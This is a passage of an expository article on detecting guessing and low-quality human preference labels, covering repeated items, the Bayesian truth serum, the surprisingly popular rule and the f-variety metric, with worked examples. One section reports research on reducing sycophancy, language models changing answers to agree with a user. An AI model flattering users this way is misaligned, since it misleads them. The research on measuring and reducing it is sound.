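| Careful, wavers slightly | 95% | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Guesses, but remembers 70% of her earlier answers | 85% | 0.78 | 0 |
| Careful, but has changed her mind on 15% of the items | 85% | 0.78 | 1 |

An annotator who always picks the longer response gets a perfect score for self-agreement without judging quality. Swapping the order of the responses on the repeat would expose someone who always picks the first one, because all her answers would reverse. To detect a preference for length, the developer could pad the losing response and see whether it now wins. Herding also inflates the score, because someone who follows a displayed vote count will repeat her answer as long as the display still favours the same response.

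Ghafouri and colleagues advise showing enough other items between repeats, which makes it harder for annotators to answer from memory. But annotators who know about the check could keep notes, and tying pay to self-agreement, as Liu and colleagues propose, would give them a reason to.

The careful annotator who changed her mind gets the same score as the guesser with a good memory, although she may have become a better judge. For example, she might have learned during the week that a confident legal answer was wrong, and now prefer the cautious one. The direction of her changes could help to identify her, because a guesser would switch from confident to cautious answers about as often as the reverse, while she would mostly switch to cautious ones. If 15 answers changed on 100 repeated items, a roughly even split between the two directions would be typical of guessing, and a split of 14 to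 1 would be very unlikely. But a growing habit, such as choosing shorter responses when tired, would also produce changes in one direction, so the developer would still need to ask her why she changed her answers.

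## Asking people to predict other people's answers

A researcher can ask someone what percentage of other people would choose each option, instead of asking her the same question twice. Her choice and this estimate form a choice-prediction pair. Chen and colleagues expect dog lovers to give higher estimates than cat lovers of the share of people who would choose dogs. When people pick blindly between "realism" and "liberalism", those who pick one have no such reason to give different estimates from those who pick the other.

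People's predictions of others' choices lean towards their own. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House published an experiment that asked students whether they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus. Students who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be than students who were not. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect and at first blamed it on a self-centred assumption that other people are like oneself. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, write that Robyn Dawes later defended it as sound reasoning from a "sample of one".

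Suppose a woman considers every share of people who prefer dogs, from 0% to 100%, equally likely, so her estimate is 50%. She prefers dogs herself, and a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer dogs if many people do. If she treats herself as a randomly chosen person, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to 67%. Someone who prefers cats and starts from the same position ends at 33%. Neither has made a mistake, even though their predictions differ.

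The gap shrinks as people learn more about the public. If both had already met 98 randomly chosen people, half of them dog lovers, their estimates would be 50.5% and 49.5%. So people may make similar predictions either because they know the public well or because they are guessing.

Researchers disagree about whether people give their own choice too much weight when predicting other people's choices. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement argued in 1994 that they do. In 2000, Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel told participants what a few random peers had chosen, and found that participants often gave their own choice less weight than a stranger's. This disagreement matters little for detecting guesses, because people's predictions depend on their own choices with or without the bias. A bigger problem would arise if someone picked at random and then persuaded herself that most people would pick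 the same, because her prediction would make a meaningless choice look sincere.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a management scientist at MIT, published a scoring method in *Science* that uses these predictions to reward honest answers. His Bayesian truth serum gives each respondent two scores. The first depends on her answer:

information score = ln( actual share who chose her answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it )

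The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. The second score depends on her predictions:

prediction score = Σ xₖ ln( yₖ / xₖ )

Here xₖ is the share of the group that chose option k, yₖ is the share she predicted, and the sum runs over all the options. Her total score is her information score plus α times her prediction score, where α is a weight.

Suppose 40% of a group choose wedding toast A and 60% choose B. Half the group predicted that 20% would choose A, and the other half predicted 45%, so the geometric mean of the predictions for A is √(0.20 × 0.45) = 0.30. Everyone who chose A gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.29. The predictions for B were 80% and 55%, with a geometric mean of about 0.66, so everyone who chose B gets ln(0.60/0.66) = −0.10. The people who chose A score higher, even though they were the minority, because A was more popular than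 the group predicted.

A perfect prediction scores 0 and any other prediction scores less. In this group, the people who predicted 45% for A get −0.005 and those who predicted 20% get −0.10. (A single prediction of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, so in practice researchers replace it with a small number such as 0.1%.)

Paying people for agreeing with the majority would encourage anyone with an unusual opinion to hide it. The truth serum is meant to avoid this herding.

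### Why honesty should pay

The dog lover who predicts 67% expects the group's average prediction for dogs to be lower than hers, because the group will include some cat lovers, who will predict less. Her prediction is her best estimate of the real share, so she expects dogs to be more popular than the group predicts and cats less popular. Averaged over all the shares she considers possible, her information score is 0.14 if she answers "dog" and −0.63 if she answers "cat". These figures are swapped for the cat lover. The argument also applies to someone who thinks she is in a minority, because her answer only has to be more common than the group predicts.

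The method requires each respondent to expect honest answers from everyone else. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that a group in which everyone reports the opposite of what they believe earns the same scores as an honest group.

The argument also needs a common prior, which means that everyone held the same beliefs about the public before consulting their own taste. Suppose a dog lover thinks that dogs and cats are equally popular, but that films about heroic dogs will lead other people to predict that 70% of people prefer dogs. She would expect "cat" to be surprisingly common and could raise her score by falsely answering "cat". Weaver and Prelec concede that a belief formed without regard to one's own preference "probably has little psychological reality".

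If people share a prior and differ only in their answers, everyone with the same answer should make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec note that in practice these predictions vary considerably. For example, a dog lover on a farm and one in a city flat have seen different samples of the public. This variation can make lying profitable, though it does not always. If the city dweller's neighbours all keep cats, she may predict that 30% of people will answer "dogs" while expecting most people to predict 50%. She would then expect "dogs" to be less common than predicted, so answering "cats" may look more profitable to her.

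The third assumption is that the group is large enough that one answer does not affect the shares. In a group of five, one person's answer is 20% of the vote. If people predicted 5% for some option, the only person to choose it would score ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, so a respondent could gain by giving a rare answer she does not believe. Weaver and Prelec found that scores were fairly stable in groups of 10 to about 35 people. But preference datasets often have only one or two labels for each pair of responses, which is far too few for the truth serum.

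Jens Witkowski and David Parkes designed a version in 2012 that works with three people and two options. Suppose Ann chooses between toasts A and B, and Bob predicts that 60% of people will choose A. The method moves Bob's prediction towards Ann's answer by its distance from the nearer end of the scale, here 40 points, so it becomes 100% if she chose A and 20% if she chose B. It then scores the adjusted prediction against the choice of a third person, Carol. If y is the adjusted prediction as a fraction, Ann gets 2y − y² when Carol chooses A and 1 − y² when Carol chooses B. Ann can expect a higher score from answering A if she thinks Carol's chance of choosing A is above 60%. She should think this if she prefers A herself, because her preference is one more piece of evidence for A than Bob had. The method doesn't need a large group but still relies on the common prior. Goran Radanovic and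 Boi Faltings extended the guarantee to questions with more than two options in 2013.

### Do the payments make people more honest?

To test the truth serum, Weaver and Prelec needed questions on which they could detect a false answer. They showed people a list of names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. Participants also estimated how many others would claim to recognise each item.

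In the first experiment, some of the 133 participants were told that honest answers would raise their scores and that the top third of scorers would each receive $25. The others were asked to be honest, and a third of them, chosen at random, received $25. Some people in each condition also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. In the second experiment, with 117 people, participants in the truth-serum condition were paid for each answer according to its information score and saw the payment immediately. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

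| Payment | Invented items claimed, first experiment | Invented items claimed, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither truth serum nor bonus | 20% | 24% |
| Bonus only | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum only | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and bonus | 14% | 16% |

People paid under the truth serum claimed nearly as many real items as people who received neither payment (57% against 58% in the first experiment and 54% against 58% in the second), so they were not just saying no to everything.

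The promise that honesty would pay might alone have caused this effect. So in a third experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people according to the scores from the second experiment, without explaining anything or asking for honesty. These participants claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments. A fourth experiment offered everyone a bonus for claiming items and compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. People who took the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for those in the truth serum group.

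The fifth experiment is closest to a subjective question. In it, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to a US arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was binding and 76% when it was hypothetical. In two hypothetical votes with truth-serum payments, support was 47% and 50%. Weaver and Prelec conclude that the payments eliminated the bias in hypothetical votes, but with fewer than 30 people per vote on average, a substantial bias could have remained. An earlier study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee found only a partial reduction.

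The first experiment shows how the method can fail. Among people who had only the bonus, claiming to recognise an invented item would have earned an average information score of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for denying it. These people exaggerated and apparently underestimated how much others would, so the false answer was surprisingly common. The same could happen with a shared surface cue such as length. If many annotators favour longer responses without expecting others to, the truth serum would reward them for it.

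### Are the best predictors the best judges?

In the second experiment, people with higher total information scores tended to say they recognised fewer invented items (a correlation of −0.60). One of the lowest scorers recognised *The Deli*, a film that never reached US cinemas, but not *The Big Lebowski*.

Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, use the prediction score to look for credible respondents. In their model, a new product is either good or bad, and only credible respondents can tell which. Suppose the two are equally likely, and 60% of people would say they intend to buy a good product, compared with 20% for a bad one. If the product is good, credible respondents predict 60% and score 0. The others predict 40%, the average of the two percentages, and score −0.08. The researcher keeps the best predictors' answers and gives the other answers little or no weight.

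Radas and Prelec tested this in three online experiments by asking people whether they would buy products such as a Bluetooth tracker, then comparing their answers with their actual decisions. In the first experiment, people chose whether to enter a lottery that committed the winner to buy, and the correction made no significant difference. In the other two, people could buy the products directly. Stated intentions exceeded actual purchases by an average of 37 percentage points, and one version of the correction reduced this gap to 29.

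The improvement is weak evidence that the method found the credible people. Purchases were far below intentions for every product, so any filter that lowered the estimates would have improved them. Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they did not check directly whether the people they kept were better informed or more attentive.

Chen and colleagues object that experts may not know the other people who answer. A professional comedian may judge wedding toasts well but have little idea what the average guest finds funny. On evenly split questions, the method can favour people with no opinion. Someone who doesn't understand "realism or liberalism?" and predicts 50% gets a perfect score if the group splits evenly. The dog lover who reasonably predicted 67% gets −0.06 if dogs and cats are equally popular.

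Radas and Prelec also interpret predictions in nearly the opposite way to Chen and colleagues. In Radas and Prelec's model, credible buyers and credible non-buyers make the same accurate prediction, so a credible person's prediction gives no information about their choice. Chen and colleagues expect informed people's predictions to depend strongly on their choices. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on how much people already know about the public.

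### Surprisingly popular answers

Predictions can also help a group find the right answer when most of its members are wrong. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, although the capital is Harrisburg. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

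Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and that 60% would say yes if it were not the capital and 90% would if it were. People who know these figures but not the answer will predict something in between, say 75%. Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% say yes and 40% say no, so "no" is more popular than the predicted 25%. Across 490 questions about subjects such as state capitals, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the answer that was more popular than predicted led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals and by 14% on general knowledge.

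The argument compares the real world with one in which the other answer is true. This comparison isn't possible for "dog or cat?", which has no true answer. If 55% of people prefer dogs but the average prediction was 65%, the rule selects "cat" only because people overestimated the popularity of dogs. Researchers can still use the rule on questions whose answers nobody can check, as long as those questions have true answers. For example, a developer could ask annotators which response most users would prefer, but this would measure the annotators' knowledge of users instead of their own preferences.

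### Uses with language models

Recent work has applied these methods to answers from language models more than to human preference data. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, study how to combine several models' answers, including on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They calculate how often one model gives an answer when another does, and use that instead of asking the models for predictions. They prove that in their setting the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under a majority vote as under the surprisingly popular rule. They attribute this to capable models sharing fewer of the systematic errors that the rule corrects in human crowds. They propose an inverse version of the rule instead, but it also assumes that one response in each pair is correct.

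Mytsyk and colleagues use the truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. They had a small model answer each true-or-false question 64 times after the user stated an opinion, and predict each time what percentage of people would say "true". They then rewarded the answers and predictions with high truth-serum scores during training, without using the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user stated one rose from 80% to 93%.

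Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that this improvement comes mainly from rewarding rare answers more. A related method that rewards rare answers but uses no predictions also reduced sycophancy, while Witkowski and Parkes's method, which uses predictions, did not. However, removing the prediction score from the truth serum eliminated its benefit. The questions had correct answers, so the experiment does not test whether the truth serum would improve data on matters of taste.

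Work on human preference annotators has mostly used checks other than predictions. Liu and colleagues repeat items, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) uses questions with known answers. One obstacle to using predictions is the extra work of making one for every comparison. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, call the truth serum's reports complicated and design payments that need only the comparisons. Weaver and Prelec suggest asking a small random sample of respondents for predictions and using these to score everyone else's answers.

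### Why the scores cannot rate a whole group

If the prediction score has a weight of 1, the truth serum's total scores always sum to zero. Let gₖ be the geometric mean of the predictions for option k. The people who chose option k are a share xₖ of the group, and each gets an information score of ln(xₖ/gₖ), so the average information score is Σ xₖ ln(xₖ/gₖ). The average of ln yₖ over the group is ln gₖ, so the average prediction score is Σ xₖ ln(gₖ/xₖ), which is the same number with the opposite sign. In the example with the two toasts, the averages are 0.055 and −0.055.

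A group of experts and a group of guessers both average zero, so a respondent's total shows only how she did relative to the rest of her group. Using the information score alone doesn't solve this, because its average depends on the choices and the predictions but not on who made which prediction.

Suppose half of a group prefer dogs and predict that 60% of the group will choose dogs, while the other half prefer cats and predict 40% for dogs. In a second group, everyone chooses by tossing a coin, and half of the people who chose each animal predict 60% for dogs and half predict 40%. In both groups, every member gets an information score of 0.02 and a prediction score of −0.02, for a total of 0. The groups' answers differ only in that everyone who predicted 60% in the first group chose dogs. F-variety measures this connection between choices and predictions, which the truth serum's scores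 don't reflect.

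## A group metric from choices and predictions: f-variety

Chen and colleagues first define a group's answers as uninformative if its members choose every option equally often and their choices are independent of their predictions. When 80% of a group choose Chick-fil-A, the feedback is informative whatever people predicted, because the choices are uneven. An even split between dog lovers and cat lovers is also informative if the two sides make different predictions. Blind picks between "realism" and "liberalism" should meet both conditions.

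F-variety is the distance between a group's actual answers and this uninformative case. To calculate it, a researcher works out what share of the group would give each combination of choice and prediction if everyone kept their prediction but chose at random. If 20% of the group predict that 70% of people will choose dogs, for example, random choice would put 10% of the group in "chose dog, predicted 70%" and 10% in "chose cat, predicted 70%". The researcher then measures how far the group's actual shares are from these random-choice shares.

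Let P(c, y) be the share of the group who choose option c and predict y, P(y) the share who predict y whatever they choose, and K the number of options. Random choice would give each cell the share G(c, y) = P(y)/K, and

f-variety = Σ G(c, y) × f( P(c, y) / G(c, y) )

where the sum runs over all combinations of choice and prediction. The function f has to be convex, which means that its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, and f(1) has to be 0, so that a cell adds nothing when its actual share equals its share under guessing. Mathematicians call a sum of this kind an f-divergence. Setting f(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(t) = t log₂ t gives relative entropy, the distance that underlies mutual information. F-variety is therefore a family of metrics, with one member for each choice of f.

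### The score for two options

The total variation version is easy to calculate by hand. At a given prediction level y, let a be the share of the group who choose dogs and b the share who choose cats. If these people were guessing, both shares would be (a + b)/2. Each actual share is |a − b|/2 away from that, so the two gaps add up to |a − b|. Total variation distance is half the sum of all the gaps:

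f-variety = ½ Σ |a − b|, summed over the prediction levels

Suppose 100 people answer "dog or cat?" and predict how many others will choose dogs:

| | Predict 30% | Predict 50% | Predict 70% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose dog | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Choose cat | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| Difference | 25 | 0 | 25 | |

The f-variety is ½ × (0.25 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.25, although the choices split exactly 50/50.

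This number can be read as a measure of how well someone could guess a person's choice from their prediction alone. The best strategy is to guess "cat" for people who predicted 30%, "dog" for those who predicted 70%, and either for the rest. These guesses would be correct for 30 + 15 + 30 = 75 of the 100 people. In general, the best possible success rate with two options is ½ plus the f-variety. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) gives the equivalent formula for classification problems with two equally common classes.

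With two options, the score runs from 0, where predictions don't help the guesser, to 0.5, where the guesser is always right. With K options the maximum is 1 − 1/K, so scores for questions with different numbers of options are not comparable. The score also separates the two groups that the truth serum could not. The group made up of dog lovers who all predicted 60% and cat lovers who all predicted 40% scores 0.5, while the group of coin-tossers with the same mix of predictions scores 0.

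### Why guessers lower the score

Chen and colleagues prove two properties of f-variety. The first, which they call separation, is that uninformative groups score 0 and all other groups score above 0. The total variation version is a sum of absolute values, so it is 0 only if every term is 0. This requires dog choosers and cat choosers to be equally common at every prediction level, which makes the choices evenly split overall and independent of the predictions. The same holds for any other f that is not a straight line around 1.

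The other property, monotonicity, is that the score falls as the share of uninformative respondents rises. Suppose a share e of the group is guessing. At each prediction level, the guessers add equal amounts to a and b, and these cancel in the difference. The sincere members' differences shrink because they now make up only 1 − e of the group. If they would score V₀ on their own, the whole group scores

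V = (1 − e) × V₀

In the example, replacing half the group with guessers cuts the score from 0.25 to 0.125, whatever the guessers predict. If everyone guesses, the score is 0. Guessing shrinks a majority's lead in preference data by the same factor, 1 − e.

For other versions of f-variety, the proof uses the fact that, for any f-divergence, the divergence of two merged groups is at most the weighted average of their separate divergences. Guessers have a divergence of 0, so the merged score is at most (1 − e) × V₀, and it can be lower. For example, the relative-entropy score of the original 100 people is 0.29 bits. Replacing half of them with guessers who all predict 50% reduces it to 0.14, but it drops to 0.07 if the guessers' predictions are spread out like everyone else's.

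The equation also shows why a developer can't work out the guessing rate from the score alone. A score of 0.125 could come from a group in which half the people guess and the rest would score 0.25 on their own, or from one in which nobody guesses but predictions depend less on choices. To tell these apart, she would need to know V₀, the score sincere people would get on this question, but she has no separate sample of people known to be sincere.

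### Why mutual information between choice and prediction fails

Mutual information measures whether choices and predictions are related, regardless of whether the choices are even, but adding guessers to a group can increase it.

If 50 people all choose dogs and all predict 90% for dogs, the mutual information between their choices and predictions is 0, because neither varies. It is also 0 for another 50 people who choose by tossing a coin and all predict 50%. When the two groups are merged, it rises to 0.31 bits. Everyone who predicted 90% chose dogs, compared with only half of those who predicted 50%, so the prediction now gives some information about the choice. A developer who used mutual information to judge annotators would conclude that the coin-tossers had improved the data.

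F-variety falls when the guessers join the dog fans, as it should. The total variation version gives the dog fans 0.5, the guessers 0 and the merged group 0.25. The two metrics behave differently because they count different groups as uninformative. Mutual information is 0 for any group whose choices and predictions are independent, so a group that always says "dog" and a group that always says "cat" both score 0. Merging two such groups can create a dependence between choices and predictions. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, an uninformative group chooses evenly at every prediction level, so merging two uninformative groups produces another one.

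The relative-entropy version of f-variety is closely related to mutual information:

f-variety = mutual information + (log₂ K − entropy of the choices)

The entropy of the choices is log₂ K when they are evenly split and 0 when everyone agrees, so the term in brackets measures how lopsided the vote is. On an evenly split question this correction is 0 and the two metrics are equal. For the merged group, the formula gives 0.31 + 0.19 = 0.50 bits.

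### What the predictions add to a simple count

A developer could skip the predictions and just measure how far the vote is from even. If a share p choose dogs, this baseline is |p − ½|, the total variation distance between the choices and a 50/50 split. F-variety is never lower. The sum of the absolute differences at each prediction level is at least as large as the absolute value of their total, so

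½ Σ |a − b| ≥ ½ |Σ(a − b)| = ½ |p − (1 − p)| = |p − ½|

The two scores are equal if the same option leads or ties at every prediction level. Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose Chick-fil-A over Panda Express. If Chick-fil-A's supporters outnumber Panda Express's at every prediction level, such as among people who predicted 60% or 70%, both scores are 0.3. Predictions raise the score only if the minority option leads at some prediction level, which is more likely when the vote is close.

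A researcher can use the same reasoning to decide how finely to record predictions. Merging two prediction levels never raises the score, and it leaves the score unchanged when the same option leads in both. In the example with 100 people, she could combine "30%" and "50%" into one category with 20 dog choosers and 45 cat choosers, and the score would still be 0.25. If she combined all three levels, the score would be 0.

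### Simulations and surveys

Chen and colleagues tested the metric on simulated respondents and on people. The simulations can show that f-variety detects guessing when sincere people's predictions depend on their choices and guessers' predictions do not. Researchers build that assumption into the simulated respondents, so surveys are needed to test whether it holds for people.

In one survey, 656 respondents answered seven questions that compared athletes. In the other, 632 respondents compared stand-up comedians, some native and some foreign. Chen and colleagues reasoned that people who know a subject should give more informative answers, so they checked whether a group who reported more familiarity scored higher than a group who reported less.

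| Questions | Number | More familiar group higher on f-variety | More familiar group higher on the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Native comedians | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Foreign comedians | 4 | 3 | 3 |

F-variety ranked the more familiar group higher on 13 of the 15 questions. The baseline did so on 8, which is about what chance would produce. If each ranking were a coin toss, the familiar group would rank higher on 13 or more questions about 0.4% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence for f-variety, because the same people answered several questions and an unusual group could have affected many of them at once.

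F-variety's advantage over the baseline is clearest on native comedians, where the less familiar group voted more lopsidedly on three of the four questions. Perhaps people who had seen neither comedian picked the more famous name while fans divided according to taste, so that lopsided voting would have been a sign of ignorance. F-variety could correct for this because the fans' predictions revealed which comedian they preferred. It had no advantage over the baseline on foreign comedians.

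Familiarity is a reasonable but indirect measure. Someone who often watches sport may watch only football and have no view about two swimmers. People also overstate what they know. Participants in a study by Weaver and Prelec claimed to recognise about a fifth of the names the researchers had invented. Such errors would make the groups more alike and harder for any metric to rank correctly, so they don't explain f-variety's success.

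Other differences between the groups are more of a problem. F-variety depends on both how many people guess and how strongly people's predictions follow their choices. Sports fans may talk mainly to others who support the same players and so overestimate those players' popularity. That would raise the fans' score even if both groups guessed equally often. Fans who follow opinion polls might instead know the real split, which would lower the score.

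Chen and colleagues also compared easy questions with hard ones, using responses from 321 people. This comparison varies the question instead of relying on what people report about themselves. But how well people know the public's views can also differ between easy and hard questions, and this affects their predictions.

A stricter test would mix invented athletes in with the real ones. Nobody can have watched an invented athlete, so any choice between two of them would be a guess or a reaction to the names. If respondents still scored well above chance, the assumption that guessers' predictions don't depend on their choices would be wrong.

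### Small groups score too high

Like other distances from a pattern of pure chance, f-variety is usually above 0 for a small group of guessers. It adds up absolute differences, so an excess of dogs at one prediction level does not cancel an excess of cats at another. If n people toss coins and their predictions are spread evenly over k levels, their average score is about 0.4 × √(k/n):

| Number of coin-tossers | 3 prediction levels | 11 prediction levels |
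|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

In the extreme case, no two people in the group make the same prediction. Each level then contains one person and one choice, so the predictions appear to reveal every choice perfectly. Twenty coin-tossers who each typed a different whole percentage would score 0.5, the maximum.

General results about histograms give a rough idea of how many people are needed. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Convergence of the Empirical Distribution*, prove that when n people fall into a fixed number of cells, the expected sum of the absolute errors in the cells' shares is at most the square root of cells/n. The expected error in f-variety is at most half that. Two choices and 11 prediction levels make 22 cells, so 2,200 people are enough to guarantee an average error of no more than 0.05. With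 three levels, 600 are enough. These figures are for the worst case, so most groups would need fewer. Jiao and colleagues show that better estimators can use n people to achieve worst-case errors similar to those of the simple method with n ln n people. For 100 people, n ln n is about 460, but the result concerns how errors shrink in large problems and doesn't guarantee exactly this gain.

The bias matters when the groups differ in size. In the athlete survey, 215 respondents said that they often watch sports and 441 did not. If both groups chose between two answers at random, with equal odds, and spread their predictions over 11 levels, the smaller group's score would average 0.09 and the larger group's would average 0.06. The sports watchers would usually score higher without knowing anything about athletes. A researcher can avoid this by repeatedly drawing 215 people at random from the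 larger group and comparing their score with the smaller group's.

She can also measure the chance level directly by keeping everyone's predictions, replacing their choices with coin tosses, calculating the score, and repeating this a thousand times. For the 100 people in the pet example, these simulated scores would average 0.07 and exceed about 0.12 one time in 20, so a real score of 0.25 is strong evidence against pure guessing. The score of 0.125 that remains after guessers replace half the group is only just outside the usual range for chance. However, subtracting the average chance score from a real score would often overcorrect, because the bias is smaller when one option is well ahead at most prediction levels.

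Sincere groups may not score much above these chance levels. *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* cites a meta-analysis of 155 tests, which found that people's tendency to see their own choice as more common is highly reliable but moderate in size. Suppose dog lovers' and cat lovers' predictions follow bell curves with centres half a standard deviation apart. An observer could then guess a person's choice correctly from her prediction 60% of the time, so an evenly split, sincere group would have a true score of only 0.10. With 100 people and 11 prediction levels, groups of coin-tossers score higher than 0.10 on average.

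### Herds can reach the maximum score

F-variety measures how far choices are from random, so it can be high when people copy each other. If everyone chooses toast A, the score is 0.5 whether they found A funnier, picked it because it was longer, or followed a vote counter that showed it in the lead.

Monotonicity does not help here, because it applies only to uninformative people who choose evenly. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A and all of them predict 50%, so the score is just the imbalance, 0.10. If a random quarter of the annotators pick B because they think it is popular, A's share drops to 45% and the score to 0.05. If half do, A's share drops to 30% and the score rises to 0.20, which is higher than with no herding, even though B wins and most annotators prefer A.

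Mytsyk and colleagues describe a related weakness in the truth serum. When they trained their language model, all 64 answers in a group could be the same option while the predictions still varied. The scoring gave such a group a generous score instead of zero.

Herding can also produce the maximum score when the vote is evenly split. This happens if annotators ignore their own taste and choose whichever toast they expect to be more popular, with half expecting A to win and half expecting B. Everyone who predicted more than 50% for A chose A, and everyone who predicted less chose B, so each choice can be inferred perfectly from the prediction. A sincere dog lover who predicts that dogs will be popular because she likes them gives the same choice and prediction as a herder who says she likes dogs because she expects them to be popular.

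People who always press the first button are a simpler problem. Showing the toasts in random order makes their choices random, and random choices lower the score.

### Well-informed groups can score zero

Suppose that half of a group loves dogs and the other half loves cats. Everyone has read a reliable survey showing that the public is evenly split, so they all predict 50%. The f-variety is 0, the same as for a group that chose by tossing coins, even though every choice is sincere. Groups that know the public well may therefore look as if they had no preferences.

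The assumption might hold even when people know a fair amount about others' answers. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, asked people to estimate how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. People who had learned about the bias, had received feedback on the actual level of agreement, or both, still gave higher estimates for their own answers. That is reassuring for questions where people have a general sense of public opinion, but someone who has just read the exact split on dogs and cats might simply predict that split.

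Boredom could lower the score, just as knowledge could. An annotator who has compared toasts for an hour may still judge each pair carefully but enter 50% for every prediction. Her choices would be useful for training, but her answers would affect the score as a guesser's do.

Total variation also ignores how far apart the predictions are. If every dog lover predicted 50.5% and every cat lover 49.5%, the score would be 0.5, as high as if they had predicted 90% and 10%. Rounding both predictions to 50% would reduce the score to 0. In practice, people's predictions vary for many reasons, which would hide a one-point gap. But a researcher should decide how to group predictions before seeing the answers, since otherwise she could choose the grouping that gave the score she wanted.

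### Guessers who believe their guesses

A respondent who picks "realism" at random may afterwards feel that she must have had a reason, and that other people probably share it. If a fifth of a group of guessers predicted 70% for whatever they had just picked and the rest predicted 50%, the group would score 0.10, the same as the fully sincere group whose predictions were half a standard deviation apart.

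There is some evidence that arbitrary choices can change preferences. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes an experiment by Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan, who told participants they were choosing between options shown too briefly to see. The options were dummies, so taste could not have guided the choice. Participants still gave higher ratings afterwards to the options they had supposedly chosen, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice. In *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression*, however, 44 participants made blind choices between landscape pictures they liked equally, and their ratings did not change significantly. The paper notes that the effect is generally small.

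These experiments measured how much people liked the options, not what they thought others would choose. Rationalising would raise f-variety only if a guess changed the guesser's opinion and the new opinion then changed her prediction. Each step probably weakens the effect, so a small increase seems more likely than a large one. Even a small increase could matter, because sincere groups may also have small scores.

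### What response pairs with few labels would require

Chen and colleagues designed f-variety for cases where many people answer one question, but preference datasets usually have many questions with a few answers each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response and found that many open datasets lack them, for instance because each annotator rated a different set of responses. Jha (2026) reports in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM has one participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has labels from two crowd workers and two experts for every pair, which is more than most datasets have.

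Four labels are far too few to score a single pair. If four people choose by coin toss and all make different predictions, they score 0.5. Even if the developer ignores the predictions, the imbalance among four coin tosses averages 0.19. To bring the average score from chance down to 0.05, she would need about 190 people per pair with three prediction levels, or about 700 with 11. With three levels, 10,000 pairs would require about 1.9 million choices, each with a prediction.

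Pooling is more practical. The developer randomly names one response in each pair A and the other B, collects each annotator's choice and her predicted share for A, and calculates one score across all the pairs. If MultiPref's annotators had also made predictions, there would be 41,844 choices with matching predictions, enough to bring the chance level with 11 prediction levels below 0.01. Guessers would still score close to 0 after pooling, because in every pair their choices are split evenly between A and B at each prediction level.

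The pooled score is never higher than the average of the true scores for the separate pairs, and it can be much lower. Suppose that 80% of annotators choose A in one pair, 80% choose B in another, and everyone predicts 50% for both. Each pair scores 0.3, but the pooled score is 0 because the preferences cancel. If everyone had correctly predicted 80% for the majority choice in each pair, the pooled score would be 0.3. Pooling therefore preserves agreement only when annotators expect it.

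The developer also can't tell from a pooled score which comparisons people guessed. She could calculate a separate score for each topic, for example to see whether annotators score lower on legal accuracy than on tone. With 250 pairs per topic, four labels per pair and 11 prediction levels, the chance level would be about 0.04. She could collect predictions for only a random sample of the comparisons, but the same person has to make both the choice and the prediction.

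The developer must also keep all the labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset in which three to five annotators compared each pair of responses, and the researchers kept the three labels that agreed most. If five annotators guessed between two options, at least three would always match, so this rule would leave three unanimous labels, with the maximum f-variety of 0.5. The real annotators used a finer scale and were presumably not guessing, but the filter would still raise the score.

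Larger groups exist for a few questions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) uses a study in which 3,744 respondents each rated all four alternatives. The researchers set aside 375 respondents to help choose which subgroups to compare, and analysed the other 3,369. At that size, with one prediction per respondent, coin-tossers would score about 0.02 on average, even with 11 prediction levels. A developer could collect similar responses for a small set of test questions and use the data to compare annotation companies or sets of instructions, instead of scoring every pair in the training data.

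### Related tests since 2021

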